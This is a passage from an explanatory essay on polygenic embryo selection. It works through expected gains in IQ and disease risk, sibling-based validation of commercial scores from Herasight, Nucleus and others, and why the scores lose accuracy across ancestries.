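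Gusev thinks that even a perfect GWAS-based score could not reach Nucleus's R². He takes 14%, an estimate from a large study of siblings, as the ceiling on R² for IQ, and his simulations give a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. The disagreement changes the gain by only about a point, because the gain depends on the square root of R².

### More embryos, and transfers that fail

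The table applies the formula to Nucleus's R² of 0.19. The last column assumes that each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth if transferred, and that the couple transfers embryos one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until a child is born. It leaves out couples who have no birth.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain over an average embryo (IQ points) | Gap between best and worst | Gain if half of transfers fail |
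|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 | 17.3 | 7.0 |

Going from two embryos to five adds 2.8 points, while going from ten to twenty adds only 1.5. A couple would need close to 1,000 embryos to double the gain from ten. Age reduces the number of usable embryos. Karavani and colleagues cite a study in which 35% of embryos had abnormal chromosomes at age 35 and 60% at age 40. At that rate, a woman of 40 would need 12 or 13 embryos to expect five with normal chromosomes.

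Failed transfers cut the gain from five embryos almost in half. Using the average number of potential births in the formula can still overestimate the gain. For five embryos with a 50% birth rate, that average is 2.5. Klausner and colleagues prove that the equivalent shortcut for disease risk always gives too optimistic an answer. Some couples will have only one embryo capable of becoming a child, which leaves them no choice. They lose more than couples with four or five such embryos gain, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before. The error is substantial up to an average of about four or five potential births per cycle, a range that includes many patients.

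Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection*, an online essay from 2016, was an early attempt to account for all the losses from abnormal chromosomes, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. Using the weak polygenic scores of that time, it estimated a gain of only 0.39 IQ points in one population of IVF patients and 0.68 in another.

### How often the best score goes to the best child

The expected gain is an average over many couples, and results for individual children vary widely around it. Suppose that siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5. Their standard deviation around the family average is then 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points, while that of their scores is 4.62. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, ρ = 0.44. With two embryos, the chance that the one with the higher score becomes the child with the higher IQ is

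1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 0.64

If a couple had five embryos that could all be born and chose the one with the best polygenic score, the child would still have about a 30% chance of an IQ below the average expected for that couple's children. If they chose at random, the chance would be 50%.

Karavani and colleagues tested this kind of uncertainty on real people. They treated the adult children of 28 large families, with 3 to 20 children per family and nearly 10 on average, as if they were embryos to choose from. They calculated a genetic score for height for each child, then compared the actual height of the highest scorer with the average height of the siblings. The average difference was close to the theoretical prediction, but results varied between families. In some, the highest scorer was 10 centimetres taller than the sibling average, and in five of the 28 the highest scorer was shorter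 than it. The highest scorer was the tallest child in only seven families. On average, the tallest child was 3 centimetres taller than the highest scorer.

This is the only part of the study that compares predictions with how siblings turned out. Twenty-eight families are too few to measure the average gain precisely, and the comparison covers height, which scores predict better than almost any other complex trait. For IQ, the top-scoring child would be the wrong choice more often.

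### How the liability threshold model treats disease

Someone either develops schizophrenia or does not, so a gain in points has no direct meaning. In *Questions and answers on our paper*, the laboratory of Shai Carmi, the senior researcher on the 2019 study, warned readers not to apply its results to disease, because risk doesn't rise in a straight line with the score. Geneticists usually handle this with the liability threshold model, which divides the liability described earlier into three parts:

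liability = polygenic score + other genetic effects + environment and chance

The parts are independent and normally distributed. Their variances add up to 1, and the score's variance is R². The threshold for falling ill is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for a disease that affects 1% of people, and 0.84 for one that affects 20%.

The same formula as before, with an SD of 1, gives the expected reduction in liability from choosing the embryo with the lowest score. If a score explains 8% of the variance, as one for schizophrenia does, the lowest-scoring of five embryos has an expected liability 1.16 × √0.04 = 0.23 standard deviations below average. On the IQ scale that would be about 3.5 points. But when a threshold is at the extreme end of the distribution, most people who are ill are just past it, so a shift of 0.23 is enough to reduce a 1% risk to about 0.5%. The same shift reduces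 a 20% risk to about 14%, a smaller relative reduction but a far larger absolute one.

*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the point with IQ. In a normal distribution, about a third of the people with an IQ below 70 are between 67.5 and 70. Raising everyone by 2.5 points, the gain that looked modest in 2019, would move that third above 70. If doctors defined a disorder as an IQ under 70, embryo selection would appear to prevent about a third of cases.

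### Avoiding the worst embryo or choosing the best

Lencz and colleagues used the model to compare two ways of selecting embryos by score. In the first, which they call high-risk exclusion, parents set aside embryos in the top few percent of risk and pick at random from the rest. Doctors tend to use polygenic scores this way in adults, and the first published clinical case also focused on high-risk embryos. In the second, lowest-risk prioritisation, parents transfer the embryo with the lowest score, even if none of the embryos is at high risk.

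Excluding embryos with risk scores in the top 2% reduces disease risk by less than 10% in relative terms, given five embryos and a score that explains up to 10% of the liability, which the researchers took as the current limit for most diseases. The reduction is small because most couples have no embryo in the top 2%, and most people who develop the disease come from outside that group. Using the same score to choose the lowest-scoring of the five embryos reduces the risk by around 50% for diseases that affect up to 5% of people. With only two embryos, the reduction is still about 20% in many scenarios. It also varies little between couples, so a few high-risk families do not account for the average.

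The team repeated the comparison with simulated embryos, using the genomes of about 2,500 people in a schizophrenia study and 250 in a study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Choosing the embryo with the lowest of five scores reduced the predicted risk by up to about 45%, slightly less than the theoretical estimate. The embryos' scores varied less than assumed in the model, by 4% for schizophrenia and 14% for Crohn's disease. As in the 2019 simulations, the outcomes were predictions, not diagnoses.

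### When halving a risk means a quarter of a percentage point

In those simulations, Lencz and colleagues assumed that Crohn's disease affects 0.5% of people. Halving that risk would lower it by 0.25 percentage points, so 400 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. For type 2 diabetes, with a prevalence of 20% and a score that captured everything common variants can explain, the relative reduction would be 43%, or more than 8 percentage points.

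A family history raises the starting risk and therefore the absolute benefit of embryo selection. If a disease affects 5% of people and has a heritability of 40%, a child with one affected parent has a 10% risk. Choosing among five embryos using a polygenic score with an R² of 10% would lower that risk to 5.8%, close to the general population's 5%.

PEStimate, a free calculator from Klausner and colleagues, performs these calculations for one disease at a time. Users enter the number of embryos, the birth rate, the prevalence, the R² of the score and the health of parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and existing children. Three of the developers' examples appear below, with the last two columns calculated from their risk figures.

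| Couple | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Relative reduction | Couples screened per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent has schizophrenia; four embryos expected, half of transfers succeed | 7.95% | 6.43% | 19% | 66 |
| A child already has type 1 diabetes, both parents have high scores; five embryos, half of transfers succeed | 4.45% | 2.24% | 50% | 45 |
| No known history of heart disease; two possible births, excluding the top 10% of risk | 8.3% | 7.91% | 5% | 256 |

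The schizophrenia case shows how much the headline figures depend on favourable conditions. Lencz and colleagues had calculated a 52% relative reduction in risk, but they assumed five embryos that would all lead to births. This couple can expect only two potential births, which accounts for most of the difference. The reduction is larger for type 1 diabetes, whose score explains 25% of the liability because a few variants have large effects.

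All these results hold only if the R² entered applies within families. Klausner and colleagues point out that Genomic Prediction's calculator uses data from unrelated people in the UK Biobank, whose scores vary more than those of sibling embryos, and so overstates the benefit.

### Choosing on several traits at once

Few parents who have paid for a full report will look at a single line of it. The embryo with the lowest diabetes risk is unlikely to be the one with the lowest cancer risk as well, so every added goal reduces the gain in the others. If parents give equal weight to T traits whose scores all correlate with one another at r, Karavani and colleagues show that the gain in each trait is

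gain for that trait alone × √((1 + (T − 1)r) / T)

When traits are unrelated (r = 0), selecting on T of them at once divides the gain in each by √T. A couple with five embryos who could gain 5.4 IQ points by selecting on IQ alone would gain 3.8 points if they also selected on one unrelated trait, and 2.7 if they selected on three others. The combined benefit still grows if parents value a standard deviation of each score equally, because four traits at half the gain each add up to twice the gain from one. Positive correlations between traits reduce the loss in each, while negative correlations increase it and can eliminate the gain.

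Companies combine the scores for different diseases into a health index, giving each disease a weight. *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026), a blog post by a prospective user, explains that the weights can come from disability-adjusted life years. This measure adds the years of life lost to a disease to the years spent ill, with more severe illness counting for more. Heart disease gets a large weight because it kills so many people. Metacelsus questions this weight because a boy born in 2027 would probably not develop heart disease until middle age, when treatment may be much better.

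Selecting embryos with an index of many diseases can reduce the risk of one disease far less than selecting with a score for that disease alone. Astral Codex Ten puts the reduction in breast cancer risk at up to 46% for parents who select only against breast cancer, and about 10% for those who select against all the diseases equally. Diabetes may be an exception, since Genomic Prediction's calculator showed a reduction of 41% with the index and 38% with the diabetes score alone. The company attributes the index's larger reduction to information from diseases that often accompany diabetes. Nobody has a formula for risk reduction across many diseases, and Klausner and colleagues expect comparisons of adult siblings in biobanks to provide better estimates sooner than theory will.

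### Side effects through shared variants

One genetic variant often affects several traits (pleiotropy), so selecting for one trait can unintentionally change another. Lencz and colleagues simulated the harmful case, in which a lower genetic risk of one disease goes with a higher risk of a second. Such negative correlations are uncommon, and a typical one is about −0.1. At that correlation, with five embryos and a score that explains 10% of the liability to each disease, selecting against the first disease would raise the risk of the second by a relative 6% or so, if each affects no more than 5% of people. For the strongest negative correlation they found in a public database, −0.3 between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease, the increase could be 11% to 22%, depending on how common the diseases are. In the simulations, the risk of the first disease always fell by more than the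 risk of the second rose.

The balance can be worse when parents select for a trait that genes predict weakly. Educational attainment, for example, has a genetic correlation of 0.28 with bipolar disorder. In Gusev's simulation, choosing the best of ten embryos for education adds about ten months of schooling and multiplies the risk of bipolar disorder by 1.4. If the disorder affects 1% of people, the risk rises by 0.4 percentage points. A higher genetic score for IQ is also associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, but a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders.

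Astral Codex Ten replies that parents would welcome a naturally gifted child without worrying about anorexia, and that selection only picks from the same natural variation. It adds that most correlations between diseases are zero or positive, so avoiding one disease tends to reduce the risk of others. Metacelsus saw this in his own embryos, where a high risk of schizophrenia tended to go with a high risk of bipolar disorder. The claim about diseases is well supported, but it doesn't rule out side effects from selecting for education or IQ, because some of those correlations are unfavorable. Gusev himself notes that the correlations come mostly from studies of unrelated people and may be weaker within families, which would make the side effects smaller.

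Karavani and colleagues mention dairy cattle and broiler chickens, in which breeding for milk and growth has caused serious health problems. The comparison is a warning about the kind of harm embryo selection could cause more than the amount, because breeders choose from large populations, which vary twice as much as siblings do, and repeat the choice every generation.

### Critics and defenders on the same numbers

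The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic. Gusev's estimate of 6 IQ points from ten embryos and Astral Codex Ten's figure of 6 from five, taken from Herasight, come from the same kind of calculation with different values of R². They disagree more about what such a gain is worth. Gusev compares it with the typical 8-point difference when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month. Astral Codex Ten calls it about a quarter of the gap between an average person and an average Ivy League student, and expects the extra income alone to repay the cost.

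Lencz and colleagues found that choosing the embryo with the lowest disease risk could reduce relative risk substantially. But in *What's the use?*, a commentary published alongside the study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that the model predicts "few benefits" from selecting against disease. Which summary is fair depends on whether the reader looks at relative or absolute risk, and on how common the disease is.

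Gusev's most important criticism is that some of these risk reductions result from where doctors set the threshold for diagnosis. He simulated selecting among ten embryos for a lower body mass index (BMI). Selection lowered the average BMI by only one or two points but cut the number of people with severe obesity, defined as a BMI above 40, by about 45%. A person with a BMI of 40 instead of 41 is not counted as severely obese but has nearly all of the same health problems. Cancer is different, because a person either has a malignant tumour or does not, so a small reduction in liability can prevent the whole disease. Schizophrenia may resemble obesity if, as some genetic studies suggest, it is the severe end of a continuum. In Gusev's simulation, when selection replaced a child who would have been diagnosed with one who would not, the second child was usually still among the 5% of people with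 the highest liability. Lencz and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on whether the threshold is real.

These objections are weaker for social groups than for couples. Luck and measurement error can outweigh a gain of a few IQ points in one child, but they largely cancel out across thousands of children, so the gain remains in the group's average. If Nucleus's R² is right and half of all transfers fail, a group in which every child was the best available from five embryos would average about 3 IQ points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, more than without selection. If only some parents selected, the group would gain proportionally less.

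## Sibling studies: do the scores predict differences within a family?

The expected gains calculated so far hold only if the scores are as accurate among siblings as the R² in the formula implies. To test this, researchers check whether a score predicts which of two adult siblings is taller, did better at school or fell ill.

### How family background gets into a score

If a GWAS finds that people with more copies of a variant stay in education longer, the variant may have acted in their parents rather than in them. Parents' genes influence how they bring up their children, what they earn and where they live. Geneticists call the resulting effect on the child genetic nurture.

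Suppose each copy of a variant adds one week to its carrier's schooling, perhaps by making reading easier. Suppose each copy in a parent also adds a week to the child's schooling, because parents who read easily keep more books at home. A child with one more copy than average got it from a parent, so the two parents together also have one more copy on average. The GWAS will therefore show two weeks per copy, but choosing an embryo with that copy would add only one.

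Ancestry can bias a GWAS in a similar way. If a variant is more common in a region with good schools, it will be associated with education even if it has no effect. Researchers adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, but the adjustment can miss local differences.

People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, or whose traits correlate with their own (assortative mating). Gusev gives an example in an earlier post, *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* (The Infinitesimal). If tall people marry thin people, their children tend to inherit variants for height from one parent and variants for low weight from the other. A GWAS of height will then also pick up variants that affect only weight.

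### Why siblings make a fair comparison

Wherever a parent carries two different versions of a variant, chance decides which one a child receives. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls this the "Mendelian lottery". Siblings draw from the same parents, so the differences between their scores have nothing to do with the family's income, region or ancestry. In the schooling example, both children get the same benefit from the books at home, and comparing them gives the correct answer of one week per copy. Since different chromosomes pass to a child independently, most of the correlation that partner choice creates between variants also disappears. The basic analysis is

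difference in trait = direct effect × difference in score + other differences

The other differences include illnesses, friends and luck. They make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as they are unrelated to which variants each sibling inherited. One sibling's genes might also influence the other sibling, for example if a studious child encourages a brother to read. Gusev writes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that such effects are almost completely unknown.

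A direct genetic effect can work partly through the social environment. If teachers gave taller pupils better marks, genetic variants that increase height would have a direct effect on marks, and that effect would disappear if the teachers stopped.

Comparing siblings wastes some information, which matters most for diseases because few families include both a sick and a healthy sibling. Alexander Young, a member of Herasight's team, developed a way to use more of it. At any place in the genome, two siblings carry on average three of their parents' four copies between them, so software can partly reconstruct the parents' scores. Researchers then estimate the direct effect of a person's own score by holding the parents' scores constant.

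Any loss of accuracy that sibling studies find adds to the effect of the halved variance described in the previous section. Herasight calculates that the halved variance alone lowers Genomic Prediction's advertised 38% reduction in diabetes risk to about 27%.

### Height, education and cognition in British twins

*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. Non-identical twins are as genetically similar as other siblings, but they are the same age. For each trait, the researchers compared the correlation between score and trait among unrelated people with the correlation between the twins' differences in score and their differences in trait. The last column of the table shows how much of the R²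 is left within families, calculated by dividing the second correlation by the first and squaring the result.

| Trait | Correlation, unrelated people | Correlation, within twin pairs | Ratio | R² remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% | 76% |
| Adult body mass index | 0.39 | 0.29 | 76% | 58% |
| School exams at 16 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 59% | 35% |
| Educational attainment | 0.29 | 0.17 | 58% | 34% |
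| General cognitive ability at 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% | 26% |

The expected gain from embryo selection is proportional to the correlation, so the ratio column shows what fraction of the gain remains within a family. Compared with estimates based on the scores' accuracy among strangers, the gain would be about an eighth lower for height and half lower for cognitive ability.

The result for education agrees with other research. Emily Merchant of UC Davis puts the R² of the latest education score at about 15% among unrelated white Americans and 5% among siblings, again a loss of about two-thirds. The figure for adult cognition is less certain. Only about 1,000 twin pairs took the cognitive tests at a typical age, and the standard error of 0.04 means the correlation within pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.23.

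Much of the drop in accuracy seems to reflect social background. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for the family's socioeconomic status, the average ratio for cognitive and educational traits rose from 57% to 78%. For education it reached about 100%, though they warn that this is nearly circular because the measure of status includes the parents' education. Partner choice probably contributes too. Lin and colleagues cite correlations between spouses of about 0.5 for education and 0.4 for cognitive ability, but only 0.15 for psychiatric problems.

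Lin and colleagues object to calling the family component a bias, because a school can use all of a score's accuracy to identify children who may struggle with reading. But parents choosing among their own embryos can use only the part that comes from direct genetic effects.

For diseases the loss appears to be smaller. Even Gusev accepts that estimates within and between families are very similar for most traits outside behaviour, cognition and social status. The sibling GWAS he relies on, a study of 178,076 siblings, found broadly the same for cholesterol and most other molecular measurements. This makes sense, because a parent's variants for breast cancer do little to change the home their child grows up in. But few academic teams had tested disease scores on siblings before the companies did. In 2020, researchers with ties to Genomic Prediction reported that when only one of two siblings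 had a disease, the affected sibling had the higher risk score 55% to 65% of the time.

### Herasight's scores for 17 diseases

The broadest test of disease scores comes from Herasight, a company that sells them. In *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at Herasight tested the company's 17 disease scores on people outside the training data. The best score explained 21% of the liability to type 2 diabetes, somewhat more than the roughly 17% implied by the company's blog post.

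They then used Young's method to estimate the direct effects. For 16 of the 17 scores they found no loss of accuracy within families. The exception was osteoporosis, for which Herasight says predictions have to be adjusted downwards.

A study that finds no loss within families may have been too small to detect one, particularly for the less common diseases. For its study of intelligence, Herasight later counted 14,354 people with high blood pressure among the siblings in the UK Biobank, but only 631 with inflammatory bowel disease and 206 with multiple sclerosis. With 631 cases, the standard error of a direct effect in that study was about 0.03. A score that explains 4% of the liability to a disease has an effect of about 0.2, so a test of that size could easily miss a loss of a quarter. The same kind of test could detect a much smaller loss for high blood pressure or diabetes.

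Herasight's rivals had published less. Orchid reports the ratio of direct to population effect for six diseases and major depression, and its sample for coronary artery disease had 2,003 cases. Herasight notes that this covers only half of the 12 diseases on Orchid's panel. Genomic Prediction says it has tested its screening on about 20,000 sibling pairs. But according to Herasight, in the company's main validation paper, from 2022, selecting between siblings with its health index did not significantly reduce the risk of 11 of the 20 diseases. Those 11 included some that Genomic Prediction still offered to screen for, such as breast cancer and schizophrenia. This does not show that the individual scores are useless, because there may have been too few cases to detect an effect, and an index of 20 diseases puts little weight on each.

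### Herasight's criticism of Nucleus

Nucleus had published no validation when Herasight launched in the summer of 2025, so Herasight used the five customer reports mentioned earlier, all of them for adults, to estimate the accuracy of Nucleus's scores. Each report gave the customer's score, the average risk of a disease and the customer's predicted risk. Under the liability threshold model, these three numbers determine R², the share of the liability that the score explains. For example, if a disease affects 5% of people and a customer's score is two standard deviations above average, a predicted risk of 7.3% implies an R² of 1%, and a predicted risk of 10.2% implies an R² of 4%.

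For most diseases, the R² implied by the reports was higher than the R² that Herasight measured when it tested what seemed to be the same scores in the UK Biobank. The most extreme case was the attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder score with 12 variants. The reports implied that it explained at least 4% of the liability, while the best academic scores, with millions of variants, explain about 1%. Herasight rebuilt the score and found that it predicted no better than chance. The implied R² for schizophrenia ranged from 0% to 5% across the five customers, though one score should have a single R².

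Astral Codex Ten called this Herasight's "most scathing attack" on a competitor. The criticism rests on five reports and on Herasight's identification of which scores Nucleus used. Herasight later removed a passage about how Nucleus translated scores into absolute risk, because ambiguous wording prevented a definitive statement. Herasight had also accused Orchid of inflating its accuracy for Alzheimer's disease by including age in the prediction. Orchid defended the practice but added a figure that excludes age to its documentation.

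In November 2025, critics on social media also accused Nucleus of using fake customer reviews. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) reports that Nucleus published a response, its main critic replied, and the claims remain disputed.

### Nucleus's Origin scores

By then Nucleus had also released new scores and tested them in siblings, which answered the complaint about missing validation more directly. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025), including Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi, presented nine disease scores called Origin in the October preprint *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*. They combined GWASs totaling about 1.5 million people. The diabetes score explained 22.9% of the liability, slightly more than Herasight's. For Alzheimer's disease, prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes, the scores captured more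 than 75% of what common variants could explain, so they can't improve much without rare variants.

The test within families covered 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. For eight of the nine diseases, the scores were about as accurate among siblings as among unrelated people. Two rival companies have now reached the same conclusion about common diseases, and it fits what geneticists expected. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Nucleus published the weights of its Origin scores, so outside researchers with access to a biobank can repeat the test.

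Nucleus Genomics claims more in its advertising than in its preprint. *Genomics Goes Public*, the press release for Origin, promises couples with five embryos a reduction of more than 50% in the risk of common diseases. The preprint estimates relative reductions of 27% to 67%, depending on the disease, and assumes that the couple has European ancestry and five chromosomally normal embryos.

### CogPGT, Herasight's intelligence score

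Intelligence is the harder case, because Lin and colleagues found that the correlation fell by half within families. Herasight released its own study as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in 2026 in the same journal as Lin and colleagues' twin study. Herasight paid for the study, and all of its authors are employees who own shares in the company.

Herasight trained its score, CogPGT, mainly on the UK Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. The company used a neural network to estimate missing results on the biobank's cognitive tests, partly from people's social circumstances and occupations. It added published GWASs of related traits but left out educational attainment, because scores based on it lose much of their accuracy within families. It computed the final weights with SBayesRC.

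Using occupation to estimate intelligence could easily bring social background into the score's weights. The sibling test checks for this, because a score that only identified prosperous families would not predict differences between siblings. Herasight kept all siblings in the UK Biobank out of the training data and tested CogPGT on their actual results.

The main test used 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry. The score's correlation with test results was 0.406, for an R² of 16.4%. The direct effect was 0.355, or 88% as large, and squaring it gives 12.6%. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an article in an online magazine, gives the effects as about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them. A second test used 736 pairs of American siblings and twins aged 9 and 10, who had taken ten cognitive tests. There the direct effect was 96% as large as the correlation, with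 a standard error of 13 percentage points.

Herasight also compared the UK Biobank siblings' education, occupations and income. The sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more education, 0.16 higher occupational status and 0.10 more family income. People usually judge social inequality by these outcomes, and the effects on them are small. Choosing among five embryos raises the score by about 0.8 standard deviations, which would mean about 0.12 standard deviations more education and 0.08 more income.

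The study found little sign of the side effects discussed earlier. American children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of psychosis and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and did not have more autistic traits. But this part of the study did not compare siblings, so family background may explain some of the apparent benefit. Within families, people with higher scores were less likely to have high blood pressure, and the score had no clear effect on most of the other 18 diseases.

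### The dispute over CogPGT

Herasight's most quoted results come after a correction for unreliable tests. People who take the 13-question test twice often get different results, and the two correlate at only about 0.61. Random error of this kind weakens any correlation with the test. The standard remedy is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

For the direct effect, this gives 0.355 / √0.61, or 0.46. R² rises from 12.6% to 20.8%, and the expected gain rises by 28%. Herasight argues that the corrected figure is the relevant one because parents are choosing a child's ability, not a score on a short quiz. That is reasonable for an estimate in IQ points, provided the error is random and the short test measures the same thing as a full IQ test.

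The second condition is doubtful because a person's stable skill at 13 verbal and numerical questions isn't the same as general cognitive ability, which also involves memory and speed. Herasight replied to such doubts by estimating general ability from eight different tests in the UK Biobank, and got a direct effect of 0.44 instead of 0.46. For the American children, the estimate depended more on the model. A simple model with one general factor gave 0.40 (16% when squared) but fitted the data poorly, while one that grouped the tests into three kinds of ability fitted better and gave 0.44 (19%). The choice of model therefore matters less than whether to correct for error at all.

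The UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the public, which Herasight says makes its estimate too low, if anything. People with low scores are more likely to volunteer if something else has helped them do well, so the lower-scoring sibling in a participating pair will tend to do better than the score alone would predict. This argument applies to the size of the direct effect. The 88% ratio might not hold in the general population, because volunteers also come from a narrower range of homes, which could hide some of the family component.

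An earlier analysis of IQ in the UK Biobank found a correlation of −0.59 between direct effects and effects associated with the parents, as if the variants that help a child directly did harm when the parents carried them. The researchers suspected that the selection of volunteers caused this, but even strong selection in their simulations produced a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev doubts that the opposite effects are real and thinks the result reflects confounding that nobody yet understands.

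The journal's reviewers objected mainly to secrecy. All three asked for full details of the algorithm, which Herasight withheld, saying that CogPGT is a commercial product. Two reviewers accepted this, but one strongly recommended rejection. The editor published the article but acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the score's accuracy.

As a substitute, Herasight built a second score that others can reproduce, using published GWAS data and standard software, and ran it through the same tests. In the UK Biobank, its direct effect after correction was 0.35, against 0.46 for CogPGT, and 82% of its effect remained within families. Among the American children, its direct effect was 0.24, against 0.41. A couple relying only on the reproducible score should therefore expect about a quarter to two-fifths less gain than CogPGT's results suggest. The second score's results do support Herasight's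 wider claim that most of the accuracy for cognition remains within families.

This conflicts with the twin study. Lin and colleagues' intelligence score and Herasight's public one draw on the same GWAS. Among unrelated people, they perform about equally well before any correction, with correlations of 0.30 at age 25 and 0.34 in the UK Biobank. Within families, the correlation is 0.15 in the twins and the effect is about 0.28 in the UK Biobank. The two studies used different tests and slightly different scales, and the twins were closer to a representative sample. Sampling error might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Until someone tests CogPGT on the twins, we won't know whether it keeps close to nine-tenths of its accuracy within families or much less.

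### What Vitruvian's 19% refers to

Nucleus's newest intelligence score, which has an R² of 19%, belongs to a set of models called Vitruvian. Radar Digital reports that the company tested the models on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, and describes the 19% as a share of "the cognitive variation considered in the evaluation". The evidence comes from the company's technical document. The intelligence result may be based on fewer than 40,000 people, because Herasight found only 4,642 pairs in the same biobank in which both siblings had taken the reasoning test.

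Nucleus's 19% is much more plausible as a figure corrected for unreliable tests than as an uncorrected one. If it was corrected, it corresponds to about 11.5% of the variation in actual results, which is close to CogPGT's 12.6%. Common variants account for about 23% of the variation in results on the UK Biobank's reasoning test among unrelated people, and somewhat less within families. An uncorrected 19% would therefore be nearly all the variation that common variants can explain, and about 1.5 times CogPGT's figure.

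On that reading, Nucleus and Gusev disagree less than they appear to. Gusev's ceiling of 14% comes from test results that weren't corrected for unreliability. If those tests were about as unreliable as the UK Biobank's, the corrected ceiling would be about 23%, and a score could explain 19% without exceeding it. The table compares the companies' percentages.

| Score | Percentage | Share of what |
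|---|---|---|
| Herasight, type 2 diabetes | 21% | Liability to the disease, among unrelated people |
| Origin, type 2 diabetes | 22.9% | Liability to the disease, among unrelated people |
| CogPGT | 16.4% | Results on a 13-question test, family background included |
| CogPGT | 12.6% | Results on the same test, direct effect only |
| CogPGT | 20.8% | Ability after correction for test error, direct effect only |
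| Herasight's score from published data | 12.5% | Ability after correction for test error, direct effect only |
| Vitruvian, intelligence | 19% | Cognitive variation within families, probably after correction |

### Children raised decades later

Sibling studies estimate the direct effects of variants in the conditions the siblings lived in, and most of these siblings grew up long ago. The UK Biobank's volunteers were born between the late 1930s and about 1970, whereas a child selected as an embryo in 2026 will leave school in the 2040s and reach the usual age for type 2 diabetes in the 2070s or later. If a cheap drug prevented diabetes in everyone by then, the direct effect of a diabetes score would fall to zero, even though the variants were the same.

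*Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* reports that accuracy already varies among people alive today and can depend on age, sex and socioeconomic status, even within one ancestry group in the UK Biobank. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* reports that as children get older, the effects of common variants on cognition grow and those of harmful rare variants fade. Direct effects drive both trends, according to the paper. Herasight, by contrast, found that its intelligence score worked equally well among American children from richer and poorer homes. But that comparison covers white families in one country at one time, and schools or workplaces could change far more in fifty years than they differ between those families now.

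Veller et al. (2024) point out in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* that siblings can differ at a variant only if at least one parent carries two different versions of it. A sibling study therefore can't measure the variant's effect in families where neither parent does. This is a problem only if the effect depends on the environment or on other genes. The estimate for a whole score then mixes a different set of variants in each family and may not describe the average effect in any group. They still expect the resulting errors to be smaller than those of an ordinary GWAS.

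Selection may also change how parents behave, and these studies could not measure that effect. The siblings' parents had not seen their children's scores, paid to choose between embryos, or been led to expect a more intelligent child.

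## Comparisons across ancestries: for whom the scores work

Most of the sibling tests in the previous section used people of European ancestry, and so did most of the GWASs behind the scores. The scores usually predict less well in people of other ancestries. Researchers measure a score's portability by dividing its R² in one ancestry group by its R² in people of European ancestry. Ancestry here means how closely a person's DNA resembles reference samples from particular parts of the world, which is not the same as race or nationality.

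Because the expected gain from choosing among embryos is proportional to the square root of R²,

share of gain kept = √(share of R² kept)

A score that keeps a quarter of its R² in a group therefore keeps half of its gain there. This assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion among siblings as among unrelated people. Few researchers have been able to check this, because most sibling data come from families of European ancestry.

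### Why accuracy falls

The main reason is that most GWAS participants have European ancestry. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* gives their share as 95.2% in February 2023, while *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 86%. Studies that used the scores were similarly skewed. According to *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations*, 67% of studies from the first decade of polygenic scoring included only people of European ancestry, and 3.8% examined African, Hispanic or Indigenous groups.

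This would matter less if every variant were equally common everywhere. A variant's contribution to the differences between people depends on its frequency, p:

variance from one variant = 2p(1 − p) × effect²

A variant that adds 1 mm per copy contributes 0.5 mm² of variance where its frequency is 50%, but only 0.095 mm² where its frequency is 5%. A GWAS is best at finding variants that are common among its own participants, and many of these are rarer elsewhere. A GWAS also misses variants that are common only elsewhere. One example is the Duffy-null variant, which is strongly associated with the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. It is so rare in white British people that scores trained on them leave it out. *Polygenic risk scores* (De La Vega and Bustamante, 2018) adds that the design of genotyping arrays further distorts scores in populations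 outside the training data.

Differences in linkage disequilibrium also reduce the scores' accuracy, because the correlation between a marker in the score and the nearby causal variant varies between populations. Suppose this correlation is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in West Africans. The marker then captures 81% of the causal variant's contribution in Europeans (0.9²) but only 16% in West Africans (0.4²), even though the variant has the same effect in both.

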